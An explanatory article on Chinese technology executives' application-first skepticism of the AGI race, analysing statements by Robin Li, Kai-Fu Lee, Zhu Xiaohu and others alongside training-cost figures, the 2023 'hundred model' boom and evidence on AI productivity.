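# Application-first skepticism of the AGI race among Chinese technology executives

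## The Chinese model boom of 2023 and 2024

Application-first skepticism is the view that AI companies should prioritize useful products over racing to build the most capable model or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Since 2023, several leaders of Chinese technology companies have argued for it in public. The best known are Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu; Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the startup 01.AI; and the management of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Baidu kept making this argument, while 01.AI left the model race and Tencent, patient at first, later raised its spending to record levels.

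People use "AGI" to mean different things. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, defines it as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest minds at every task. The paper also describes a Chinese term, "general AI", for systems with broad abilities, which is associated with aims such as raising manufacturing productivity and tailoring models to particular industries. An executive may therefore dismiss AGI as the paper defines it and still be keen on general AI.

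### Making and selling a language model

Much of the dispute is about costs, which depend on how companies build language models. A language model predicts the next token in a text, often part of a word. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The result is a foundation model, a general-purpose base for many products. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the best capability of its time. Post-training, usually much cheaper, then adapts the model to follow instructions or do particular tasks.

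*Yi* (2024), an account by 01.AI's engineers of the company's first models, shows how much larger pretraining was than post-training. The engineers pretrained the models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, then post-trained them for 300 steps on fewer than 10,000 example dialogues, which they wrote and checked by hand. They noted that pretraining can occupy thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) for months. They based the architecture on Meta's code for its LLaMA models and credited the results mainly to their work on the data.

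Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, uses computing power every time, so sellers charge by the token. 01.AI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Yi-Large, a larger model it introduced in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). At those prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens brings in a little over one cent.

A developer can spend more on training a model in order to spend less on each answer, as 01.AI did. It chose a fairly small model, with 34 billion parameters, so that a compressed version would run on a consumer graphics card. To make up for the size, it trained the model on about three times as many tokens as would have made the most efficient use of its training compute.

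A company has to pay for pretraining before it has any customers, and the cost is the same whether the model attracts ten users or ten million. If a company spends $40 million on training and earns $1 per million tokens after paying for inference, it has to sell 40 trillion tokens to recover the training cost, and a better or cheaper rival may appear before then. The $40 million is realistic: *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that amount for the hardware and energy used in GPT-4's final training run. This is an amortized cost, so for hardware it includes only the share of the chips' value that the run used up. Buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million. The amortized cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

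The industry is usually described as a stack, with chips at the bottom, followed by the cloud services that rent out computing power, the models, and the application layer. Applications include chatbots, search, office software and, increasingly, agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Baidu is one of the few companies with a business at every level, from its Kunlunxin chip unit to consumer apps. A firm can also work in the application layer alone, either by paying another company for tokens or by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The lower levels require the most capital expenditure, which here means spending on servers, chips and data centers.

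### The "war of a hundred models"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The Information noted that the Chinese government blocks OpenAI's and Google's services, which left the domestic market open to anyone who could build a substitute. Investors wanted one quickly, and Baidu's shares rose almost 15% in February 2023 on news that its ChatGPT rival was coming. When Li unveiled it on March 16 with prerecorded demonstrations, he conceded that it was "not perfect yet" and said he was launching it because "the market demands it" (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*). Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed 6.4% lower that day.

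Dozens of companies, universities and institutes did the same. Colville, in *Hundred Model War*, traces one of the earliest printed uses of that phrase to a March 2023 podcast, in which an unnamed entrepreneur expected competition to leave only a few strong models. By September a senior Tencent executive had spoken of a "war of hundred models", according to The Japan Times (2023). State media enthusiastically adopted the phrase, which reminded some readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a celebrated 1940 campaign against the Japanese army.

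Some entrants had no product in mind but hoped to make a fortune from a model that the whole country would use. Another entrepreneur quoted by Colville said that a company that stayed out would look inactive. *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023) reported that local governments helped by offering public computing power. Kai-Fu Lee gave Cheng a more strategic reason for building models in China: foreign developers might withdraw their open models, and even if they didn't, those models would limit what Chinese companies could do.

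The usual statistic for the boom, that China had 79 large models in June 2023 and 238 in October, is less reliable than it looks. A research institute under the science ministry arrived at the figure of 79 by counting models with more than 1 billion parameters. ThePrint reported the breakdown by year: 2 in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first months of 2023. So 60 of the 79 date from before 2023, and ChatGPT can have prompted few of those.

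Robin Li gave the figure of 238 in a Shenzhen speech on November 15, 2023, in which he criticized the boom as wasteful and asked for more applications. *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models* (Deng, 2023) reported the figure, and *Baidu warns China's AI models rush risks wasting resources* (Free Malaysia Today, 2023) adds that Li took it from a third-party report. It is unclear whether that report used the institute's threshold, so the apparent tripling in a few months may partly reflect a change of definition.

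A consultancy cited in Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) counted about 130 models launched between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the last seven months. Those 64 are more than three times the institute's count of 19, for a period only about two months longer. The number of models was clearly rising, and it kept rising after that. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) puts the total at 1,509 by July 2025.

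Far fewer of these models mattered commercially. A developer needed state approval to offer one to the public, and MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* reports that the first eight approved models reached users only in August 2023. The approved list later grew to 117. Colville cites government statisticians who judged in March 2024 that only about 100 models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Many closely resembled one another, down to the layout of their web pages. Developers had little else to set their models apart, so they cut prices, and by July 2024 People's Daily Online was writing of a "Hundred Model Price War". Each cut meant that a company that had already paid for pretraining would take longer to break even.

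### Baidu, Tencent and 01.AI

Baidu, founded in 2000, runs China's best-known search engine and earns most of its revenue from advertising. In 2023, online marketing brought in RMB 81.2 billion of its RMB 134.6 billion in revenue, about 60% (Baidu, 2024). The company released its first ERNIE model in 2019, well before the boom (TechNode, 2023). Li unveiled the chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, and Baidu opened it to the public that August and released a new version of the model, Ernie 4.0, in October. Baidu also runs a cloud business and a robotaxi service, Apollo Go.

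Tencent, a much larger company, started in Shenzhen in 1998 and owns WeChat, which together with its mainland version, Weixin, has about 1.4 billion monthly users. Games bring in the most revenue, RMB 241.6 billion of the RMB 751.8 billion that Tencent (2026) reported for 2025. Financial technology and business services, which include its cloud, brought in RMB 229.4 billion, and advertising brought in RMB 145.0 billion. Tencent's first general foundation model, Hunyuan, appeared on September 7, 2023 (Cao, 2023), almost six months after Ernie Bot's debut. It had more than 100 billion parameters. In its launch announcement, Tencent offered the model to businesses through its cloud and said it had already connected the model to 50 of its existing products, including games, advertising tools, video meetings and Weixin search.

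01.AI had no older business to fund it and relied at first on investors' money. Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, founded it in Beijing in 2023 to build language models. That November it released its first models, the open-weight Yi series, and the larger one, Yi-34B, beat Meta's Llama 2 on key measures. At the same time, a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit valued the company at more than $1 billion, less than eight months after its founding, according to Bloomberg's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*. Before that round, it had borrowed tens of millions of dollars, partly to pay for training, according to *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says* (Liao, 2023). In May 2024, before it changed course, the company released Yi-Large, a paid model for business customers, to recover some of this money.

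### Chip limits and DeepSeek

The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the leading maker, had responded to the first rules with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, but the second set covered the H800 too. Scarcity strengthens the case against duplicate models, since every redundant pretraining run uses chips that could have served customers. The shortage also gave China a reason to make more of its own chips. Rupert Hoogewerf, whose Hurun Report ranks Chinese companies, said the restrictions had sped up the push for self-reliance in computing, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026).

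In December 2024 DeepSeek, a small lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published DeepSeek-V3 with open weights. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts that reduces computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported results comparable to those of leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though V3 trailed both in English factual knowledge and was slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks.

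In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company built it from V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Between stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also fine-tuned the model on examples. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. R1's gains therefore came from post-training a base model that DeepSeek had already paid to pretrain.

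The training cost DeepSeek reported for V3, $5.576 million, startled people. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, an extension that lets the model handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

DeepSeek said that the sum excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the 2,048 chips, the cost of serving users, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as the final run. If DeepSeek was typical, that alone would raise the cost to about $7 million to $22 million. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

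The figure is credible within its limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a standard formula to V3's size and data and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, for performance that was no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That paper treats V3 as evidence that export controls cannot entirely stop a country from building models near the frontier. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, however, said that the lab's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

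## Five claims that are often taken for one

An executive who advises companies not to chase AGI may be relying on any of several claims. Five are most common in the Chinese debate, and different evidence would refute each one.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI is distant. | Within a few years, AI systems match people across nearly all intellectual tasks. |
| 2. AGI as one model that is best at everything is a mistaken goal. | A single general model beats specialized models in their own fields at a similar cost. |
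| 3. Most of the economic value will arise in applications. | Over many years, the sellers of chips, cloud services and models earn more than the sellers and users of applications gain. |
| 4. Being first with a model matters little. | Customers stay with the first seller after a rival offers an equally good model for less. |
| 5. Most companies cannot afford the race. | Companies of ordinary means keep up with the frontier through several generations of models. |

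The claim that AGI is "distant" is vague without a date and a definition of AGI. "Economic value" could mean revenue, profit or the benefit to users. A factory that saves money with AI gains from an application even if no software company earns much from it. The value of ChatGPT is also hard to divide between the application and the underlying model, because OpenAI owns both. "The race" here means staying at the frontier. A company that can't afford that might still be able to follow some months behind, which may cost far less.

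### Why none of the claims implies another

None of the five claims implies any of the others, because for each one there is a coherent future in which it is true and the other four are false.

Even if AGI is forty years away because researchers lack some basic idea, a single all-purpose model could still be the right goal. In the meantime, ordinary language models might be cheap to train, and whoever released one first might keep its customers and earn most of the industry's profit.

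Or suppose AGI arrives in three years as a collection of specialized models that pass work to one another, because a specialist always beats a generalist of the same cost. Building a single best model would then have been the wrong goal, even though AGI was near. The makers of the specialized models could still take most of the profit, keep the customers they won first and train their models cheaply.

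Applications could earn most of the money even if one general model soon did everything best and most companies could afford to build it. Being first could still matter a great deal in that case, because the first company to have the model would put it into its own search engine and office software, and the users it gained might never leave.

If rivals could copy any new model within weeks, being first would matter little. But AGI might still be only a year away, and it might be a single model that many companies could afford to build. Competing model sellers might also earn more in total than application companies if they sold enough.

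Someone who firmly believes in the AGI race can also accept that most companies cannot afford it. They might expect one general model to reach AGI soon and its maker to take most of the profit. The prospect of so much profit would push the leaders to spend more, which would drive poorer companies out.

The claims can still be evidence for or against one another. If AGI is near and each generation of models helps to build the next, a small lead could grow, and being first would matter more. Cheap copying makes a lead less valuable, but it also lets more companies stay close to the frontier. Anyone who says both that copying is cheap and that most companies should give up building models therefore needs to explain how the two claims fit together.

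### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast and his company's strategy

A company's decision not to pursue AGI is separate from the belief that the technology is distant, and the decision may be a good one even if AGI arrives soon.

Kai-Fu Lee's statements in 2024 show how much the two can differ. When 01.AI introduced Yi-Large in May, Lee said that AGI had been his dream for more than 40 years and that he had said so in his doctoral application. 01.AI had already started training a trillion-parameter successor, according to Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’*.

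By December the company was turning away from the largest models. Yet that month Lee predicted AGI in about seven years (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). He relied on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put AGI slightly earlier, at around 2030. By Lee's account, Epoch had measured the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that another of the same size, perhaps by GPT-6 or GPT-7, would bring AGI. Lee called the prediction "quite reliable". In the same interview he said that 01.AI required its researchers to avoid "overly ambitious AGI experiments".

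A loss of faith in AGI therefore can't explain the change at 01.AI. Lee said a company's strategy has to suit its circumstances. IBM had built huge, expensive computers for business, while Microsoft and Apple made personal computers that anyone could use. 01.AI had chosen, for now, to follow Microsoft and Apple's example.

Lee made the point about affordability more directly in a 2025 interview with Bloomberg. He said that fewer and fewer companies were pretraining very large models, and that in China he expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to remain. *彭博社对话李开复*, 01.AI's own account of the interview, adds that the company had decided to build its business software around DeepSeek's models. So Lee thought that most companies could not afford the race, without thinking that AGI was distant.

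Lee's seven-year forecast is for a weaker kind of AGI than the one defined in *Two Loops*, which covers every cognitive domain. He expected AI to be able to do more than people can, but he thought it might never do everything that people can.

Robin Li, almost the reverse case, doubts that one model could ever be better than everyone at everything, yet Baidu trains its own foundation models. In *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), he says the company does so to solve problems in its applications. An executive's view of AGI is therefore a poor guide to whether the company builds models.

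DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had a strategy that matched his beliefs about AGI. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, he said "We’re going to do AGI" and that his company would not turn to applications prematurely.

### Borderline cases: Dowson Tong and Song-Chun Zhu

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said that people talking about AI tend to think of "one big super system" and call it AGI, when in fact many types of models serve different purposes. His claim is weaker than the similar-sounding claim that a single best model is a mistaken goal. Tong was describing the models that exist and the choices customers want. He did not say that nobody should try to build a system that does everything, or that such a system was far off.

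He also had a commercial interest. Tencent Cloud (2026) says in the press release containing the remarks that its strategy is to offer tools that work with any model, so customers can choose. A cloud company that rents out many models gains when customers believe they need more than one.

Tencent had not given up on general models either. In the same release, it promoted its Hunyuan 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 406 billion parameters, of which the model uses 32 billion at a time. According to the release, Tencent had launched more than 30 models in the past year and was using Hunyuan in over 900 places in its own business. Tong's remarks are best read as a statement of product strategy that includes a mild doubt about AGI. They leave open whether being first matters. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, had answered that question in 2023 with a comparison to the light bulb.

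The scientist Song-Chun Zhu is critical of the current AI race, but he is not an application-first skeptic, because he wants general AI and doesn't ask companies to put products first. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes an interview in which he objects to the American focus on language models that need huge amounts of data and computing power. He wants China to try several other routes to general-purpose AI, including models of human cognition.

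### Zhu Xiaohu

Zhu Xiaohu, also known as Allen Zhu, is a managing director of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures and was an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi. He has argued for applications more bluntly than most executives. "I believe in applications and those that can commercialise immediately," he said in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*. He had not invested in any Chinese language-model companies the year before, and he thought other funds were investing in them out of fear of missing out.

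Zhu believed AI was important. In Huawei's *Small companies should embrace AI, says VC investor Allen Zhu*, he told businesses to embrace ChatGPT immediately or expect to close very soon. But he advised start-ups to leave foundation models to others, and repeated this advice at a Beijing technology forum in 2025, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*.

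Zhu Xiaohu explained his reasons most fully in *对话朱啸虎* (饶, 2026), a September 2026 interview for Tencent News. He said American companies might spend $500 million to $1 billion training a new frontier model, and Chinese companies could catch up in two months for about 1% of the cost. A company that sells access to its model could then lose all its customers overnight to a rival charging 5% or 10% of its price. He expected gross margins on model access to end up at 10% to 20%, like those of water and electricity companies. Once no company had a technical lead, success would again depend on controlling the entry point for users, winning customers cheaply and holding their past data. He expected applications to take off in 2027.

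Zhu held that most value will arise in applications and that being first matters little. He also believed that start-ups should stay out of the race, but his figures weaken the argument that cost is the reason. They put the cost of catching up at one percent of $500 million to $1 billion, or $5 million to $10 million, which a promising start-up can raise. Catching up is probably more expensive than that, because DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 falls within that range but was only part of what the model cost. Still, if Zhu is even roughly right, the better reason for a start-up to stay out is that a model anyone can copy won't earn much.

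He also did not think that application start-ups would necessarily keep the value that applications create. In 2025 he called AI applications "shell wrappers" that needed some other advantage, such as specialized data or deep integration into a customer's work. In 2026 he told 饶 that office agents would belong to the big technology companies, which already hold their customers' chat histories and documents, and he named Tencent's WorkBuddy as the leader. That endorsement deserves some caution, because Tencent runs the news service that published the interview and GSR pays for WorkBuddy.

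Zhu's view of AGI is less clear. In early 2025 he said that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in it, according to 字母榜's column *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?", 2026). The remark implies that he had not believed in AGI before, but he may have thought it distant, impossible or just badly defined.

That March, Zhu said he would join a DeepSeek funding round at any price. DeepSeek raised 51 billion yuan in June 2026 at a valuation of 400 billion yuan, but GSR did not invest. Zhu said the price was out of his firm's range. By September two of the model start-ups he had avoided, Zhipu and MiniMax, were public companies worth HK$360 billion and HK$100 billion. The delivery company Meituan had a paper return of 428% on its investment in one of Zhipu's funding rounds.

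Zhu's skepticism was expensive as investment advice, and 字母榜 concludes that he was wrong about returns. His claims about the industry are harder to judge. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the column notes that Anthropic was the only foundation-model company publicly reported to be making a profit. Zhu also predicted in 2024 that no independent model companies would exist by 2029. The listings count against that forecast, but a public company can still fail or be bought by a larger one.

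Zhu's skepticism also came partly from the way he invests. He likes to spend one or two million yuan to find out whether a product has paying users before he commits more. This works for a small application, but a foundation-model company has to spend heavily on research before it can find out. He applied the same test to humanoid robots, and his fund exited several robot companies in 2025, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. He now admits he left the field a little early.

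### Wang Xiaochuan and Baichuan

Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search company Sogou, started Baichuan in April 2023. DoNews' *百川智能*, a running list of news about the company, shows that he set out to build a Chinese OpenAI and expected to release China's best large model within the year. He also promised to be one step behind OpenAI in ideals and three steps ahead in putting AI to use. Zhu talked to him about the company but lost interest because he couldn't see how investors would get their money out.

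Wang was still confident about the technology in September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. In an interview republished by the investment platform 扬帆创投, he said that reinforcement learning would let AI go beyond the limits of its original data. He expected at least one model start-up to succeed against the big companies. He also said that models needed a definite use, such as medical advice, to drive their development and adoption. This last point supports a focus on applications, but an AGI optimist could easily agree with it.

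In March 2025 DoNews carried a report that Baichuan had stopped training new general models and was dropping its business customers to concentrate on medicine. Less than eight months earlier, the company had raised 5 billion yuan at a valuation of 20 billion. Wang may have judged that the money would not pay for frontier models for long, but Baichuan had not obviously run out of it.

There is also a more personal explanation for Wang's strategy. When he founded Baichuan, he said he wanted to spend the next twenty years contributing to the life sciences and medicine, according to 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026). Nearly all his co-founders opposed the shift to medicine because it meant giving up a large market and could make it harder to raise capital. By July 2026 all the co-founders had left. Wang chose an application-first strategy for his own company without clearly holding any of the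 five claims.

Baichuan's results since then give some evidence on whether it makes sense to aim for a single best model. In June 2026, Baichuan and researchers at Tsinghua University released Baichuan-M4, a large model enhanced for medical work. It ranked first on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and on its "Hard" and "Professional" versions. *百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (可, 2026) reported that M4 beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that its hallucination rate was only 3.3%.

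So a specialized model could still beat strong general ones in medicine in mid-2026. But this is one field at one moment, and a later general model could retake the lead without any special attention to medicine. The advantage would count heavily against the goal of a single best model only if it lasted through several generations and appeared in other fields too.

By July 2026 Baichuan was testing two models on real patients' cases, a cancer model developed with the National Cancer Center and a pediatric model developed with Beijing Children's Hospital, according to 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026). Wang has described three possible sources of income: patients who pay for extra services in Baichuan's family-doctor app, drug companies that want help managing treatment, and hospitals that want to attract and keep patients. According to 达摩财经, it is an open question whether any of them will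 pay. Baichuan also has to compete with medical services from Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan, which already have far more users.

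## Robin Li's argument that value lies in applications

Robin Li has argued since 2023 that the value of AI lies in applications and that the industry puts too much effort into models. At first he objected mainly to waste. By late 2026 he was warning more broadly that the boom could turn out to be a bubble if the companies that adopt AI don't make more money from it.

### Li's statements from 2023 to 2026

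Li made an early version of the argument at a World Internet Conference event in June 2023. According to a summary on BestHub, he said that a country's success in AI would depend on how many AI-native applications it had and how much they raised productivity, rather than on how many models it had. An AI-native application depends on the abilities of new models, much as WeChat depends on the smartphone.

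In his Shenzhen speech that November, he said China needed a million such applications but not 100 large models, as Deng reported. He also criticized companies and cities that were hoarding chips and building computing centers to train their own models from scratch. According to the South China Morning Post, he expected these models to lack "emergent abilities", meaning the ability to do a new task after a few prompts, because they would be too small and have too little training data. He asked the government to support demand instead, by encouraging companies to build applications on large models.

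At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Li called both open and closed models useless without applications (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). He also warned developers against the "super app trap" of judging success by whether a product reaches a billion daily users (Chen, *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*). He preferred "super capable" applications, which may have far fewer users but do something valuable for an industry. One of his examples was a model that handled a courier order in 19 seconds instead of three minutes.

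At Baidu's Create developer conference in April 2025, Li said that without applications even the most advanced models and chips were "essentially meaningless", according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. He added a complaint about the pace of releases, saying that developers had launched or updated more than 100 large models in two quarters and that people building applications feared their work would soon be obsolete. In the same speech he introduced two new Baidu models and a cluster of 30,000 Baidu-designed chips.

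By Create 2026, in May, Li thought the balance between models and applications had begun to change. TechNode (2026) quotes him as saying that, for the first time, an application rather than a model had made AI go viral. He meant agents that keep running, carry out tasks over time, and don't depend on any one model.

Li made his most pessimistic statement on November 17, 2026, at the APEC CEO Summit, also in Shenzhen. According to Caixin's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026), he said AI would be a bubble if most companies using it saw no growth in profit. He said models were improving quickly, cloud rents were rising and companies were buying token allowances for their staff, but applications were spreading more slowly than he had expected.

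### The argument step by step

Li has not set the argument out formally, but his statements fit together roughly like this:

1. In the long run, the people and companies that use applications pay for the models, cloud services and chips underneath.
2. Applications don't yet create enough value to cover those costs.
3. Investors won't make up the difference forever.
4. More work on applications would now add more value than more work on models.

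Developers should therefore move their effort from models to applications.

The first premise is almost a matter of accounting. Each level of the industry, from chips up to applications, sells to the one above it. Unless someone outside this chain eventually pays for something useful, the money can only come from investors or from a company's other businesses. Baidu, for example, can fund models from its advertising revenue, but it will want those models to improve its search engine or advertising.

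Li could be right that useful applications must support the industry, but the leading model developers could still get the money by selling the best ones. Developers such as OpenAI also sell applications. Cheng notes in *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI’s next value metric* that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $14 billion at the start of 2026, although its Claude models had far fewer users than ChatGPT.

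The fourth premise is the weakest. There may have been few good applications in 2023 because the models weren't good enough, in which case the way to get more applications was to improve the models. Li himself said at Create 2026 that the industry's main breakthroughs in the previous few years had come largely from better foundation models. The agents he was promoting there needed those improvements.

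### The pyramid in numbers

Li explained the second premise most fully in November 2025, in the interview that Campbell published in TIME the following January. He described the industry as a pyramid, with most of the value in chips, perhaps a tenth as much in models, and even less in applications. He called this unhealthy because applications had to create much more value to sustain investment in models and chips.

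Suppose chip makers take in 100 this year, model developers 10 and application companies 5. (Li gave no number for applications, so the 5 is only an illustration.) Even if the combined 15 from models and applications came entirely from customers outside the industry, it would fall 85 short of what the industry spent on chips.

That comparison overstates the gap during a boom, because chips last several years. If they last five years and sales have doubled annually, chip makers sold 100 this year, 50 last year, and 25, 12.5 and about 6 in the three years before that. Spread over five years, these purchases cost about 39 a year, which leaves a gap of 24. But if chip sales then stayed at 100, the annual cost would climb to 100 within four years, and revenue from models and applications would have to grow more than sixfold in that time to cover it.

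At the Baidu World conference that same month, Li said he wanted the AI industry to be structured as an inverted pyramid. Models should produce 10 times as much value as chip makers earn, and applications 100 times as much, according to 青山 (2025), in *李彦宏:AI产业结构正转变为健康的“倒金字塔*. If chip makers earn 100, models should produce 1,000 and applications 10,000. In the English press release from Baidu (2025), however, applications should create 100 times the value of models, which would be 100,000 in this example.

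Both versions blur the difference between creating value and collecting revenue. If a factory pays 1 million yuan a year for a scheduling agent that saves it 10 million, the agent creates 10 million yuan of value, but the factory keeps 9 million of it. Only the 1 million yuan that the factory pays can support the agent's developer and its suppliers. The developer might spend 300,000 yuan of that on tokens, and the model company would spend part of the 300,000 on chips.

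Applications could therefore already create far more value than chips do while earning much less revenue. The industry could also support itself without ratios anywhere near Li's. If users paid 130 a year for applications, and the models, cloud services and chips behind them cost 110, the application companies would only need to cover their own costs with the remaining 20. Li's multiples of 10 and 100 are best read as meaning "much more".

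### Did duplicate models waste resources?

Li was probably right that many of the near-identical models of 2023 were redundant. Most of the open Chinese ones had 6 billion to 13 billion parameters, according to the South China Morning Post, and training them tied up scarce chips and engineers.

But DeepSeek was also a newcomer in 2023. If its founder had taken Li's advice that November, it would not have built V3 or R1. Nobody could have known in advance which newcomers would succeed, so finding out required some duplicated effort.

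Competition also made models much cheaper. Less than a year after 01.AI introduced Yi-Large at $2.50 per million input tokens, Baidu charged 0.8 yuan, about 11 US cents, for the same amount on Ernie 4.5 Turbo. That was less than a twentieth of the price, though the models differ. TMTPost reported that Baidu advertised the price as 40% of DeepSeek-V3's, and the price of its reasoning model X1 Turbo as 25% of DeepSeek-R1's. Li told Campbell that steep competition and customers with less money to spend had forced Chinese developers to keep cutting the cost of inference. He did not connect this with his complaint that there were too many models.

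If 200 developers had each spent $5.6 million, DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3, the total would have been about $1.1 billion. Most 2023 models were much smaller than V3 and probably cost less to train, although the $5.6 million leaves out other development costs. Yang reports in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. By comparison, a price cut of one yuan per million tokens at that volume is worth 140 million yuan a day, or about 51 billion yuan ($7 billion) a year.

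The second figure overstates the boom's benefits. Companies use many of those tokens in their own products, and customers would have used fewer at higher prices. Some developers may also have cut prices below cost, with investors in effect paying part of the customers' bills. And a few strong developers could have produced most of the competition without 200 weaker ones. Li's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of the weakest projects, but a policy of discouraging newcomers could easily have cost more than it saved.

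### Are companies that adopt AI failing to profit?

At the APEC summit, Li said that most companies had not yet seen meaningful gains in revenue or profit from AI, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). Neither Yicai nor Caixin reports figures from him to support this. The best recent evidence comes from software, where AI tools spread early and researchers can measure several stages of production.

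In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before AI tools were so common. They compared how each pair's output changed at different stages, from lines of code to published releases.

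Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, or saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The researchers think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to release.

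They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this far below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how strong the effect is:

Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because reviewers can't keep up. If the company doubles the code and also doubles the human work, for example by moving programmers into reviewing and testing, output doubles.

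This fits the explanation Li gave at Baidu World in November 2026. He compared AI to the electric motor and said companies had replaced the motor without redesigning the factory, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). He wanted companies to organize work around tasks instead of fixed jobs, record what experienced employees know, and set measurable goals that AI could work toward repeatedly. Demirer similarly recommends smaller teams, with more people working on the late stages where projects get stuck, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

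The researchers also found moderately more new apps overall across the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Either way, a million more applications, as Li wanted in 2023, could add very little value if hardly anyone uses them.

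The study also weakens his case for moving effort away from models, because better models were still making applications more valuable, at least in this field. The gains grew with each generation of tools, and their timing followed major model launches. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for the full set of tools.

However, Demirer and colleagues did not measure profit, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. Li expects much of the value to come from such software. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not apply to other industries, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

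There is less evidence about China. AI helped write 12% of new code there in early 2025, compared with 29% in the United States, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that all of the measured gains went to experienced programmers. The gap between China and the United States supports Li's view that adoption has been slow, but the data predate most of today's coding agents.

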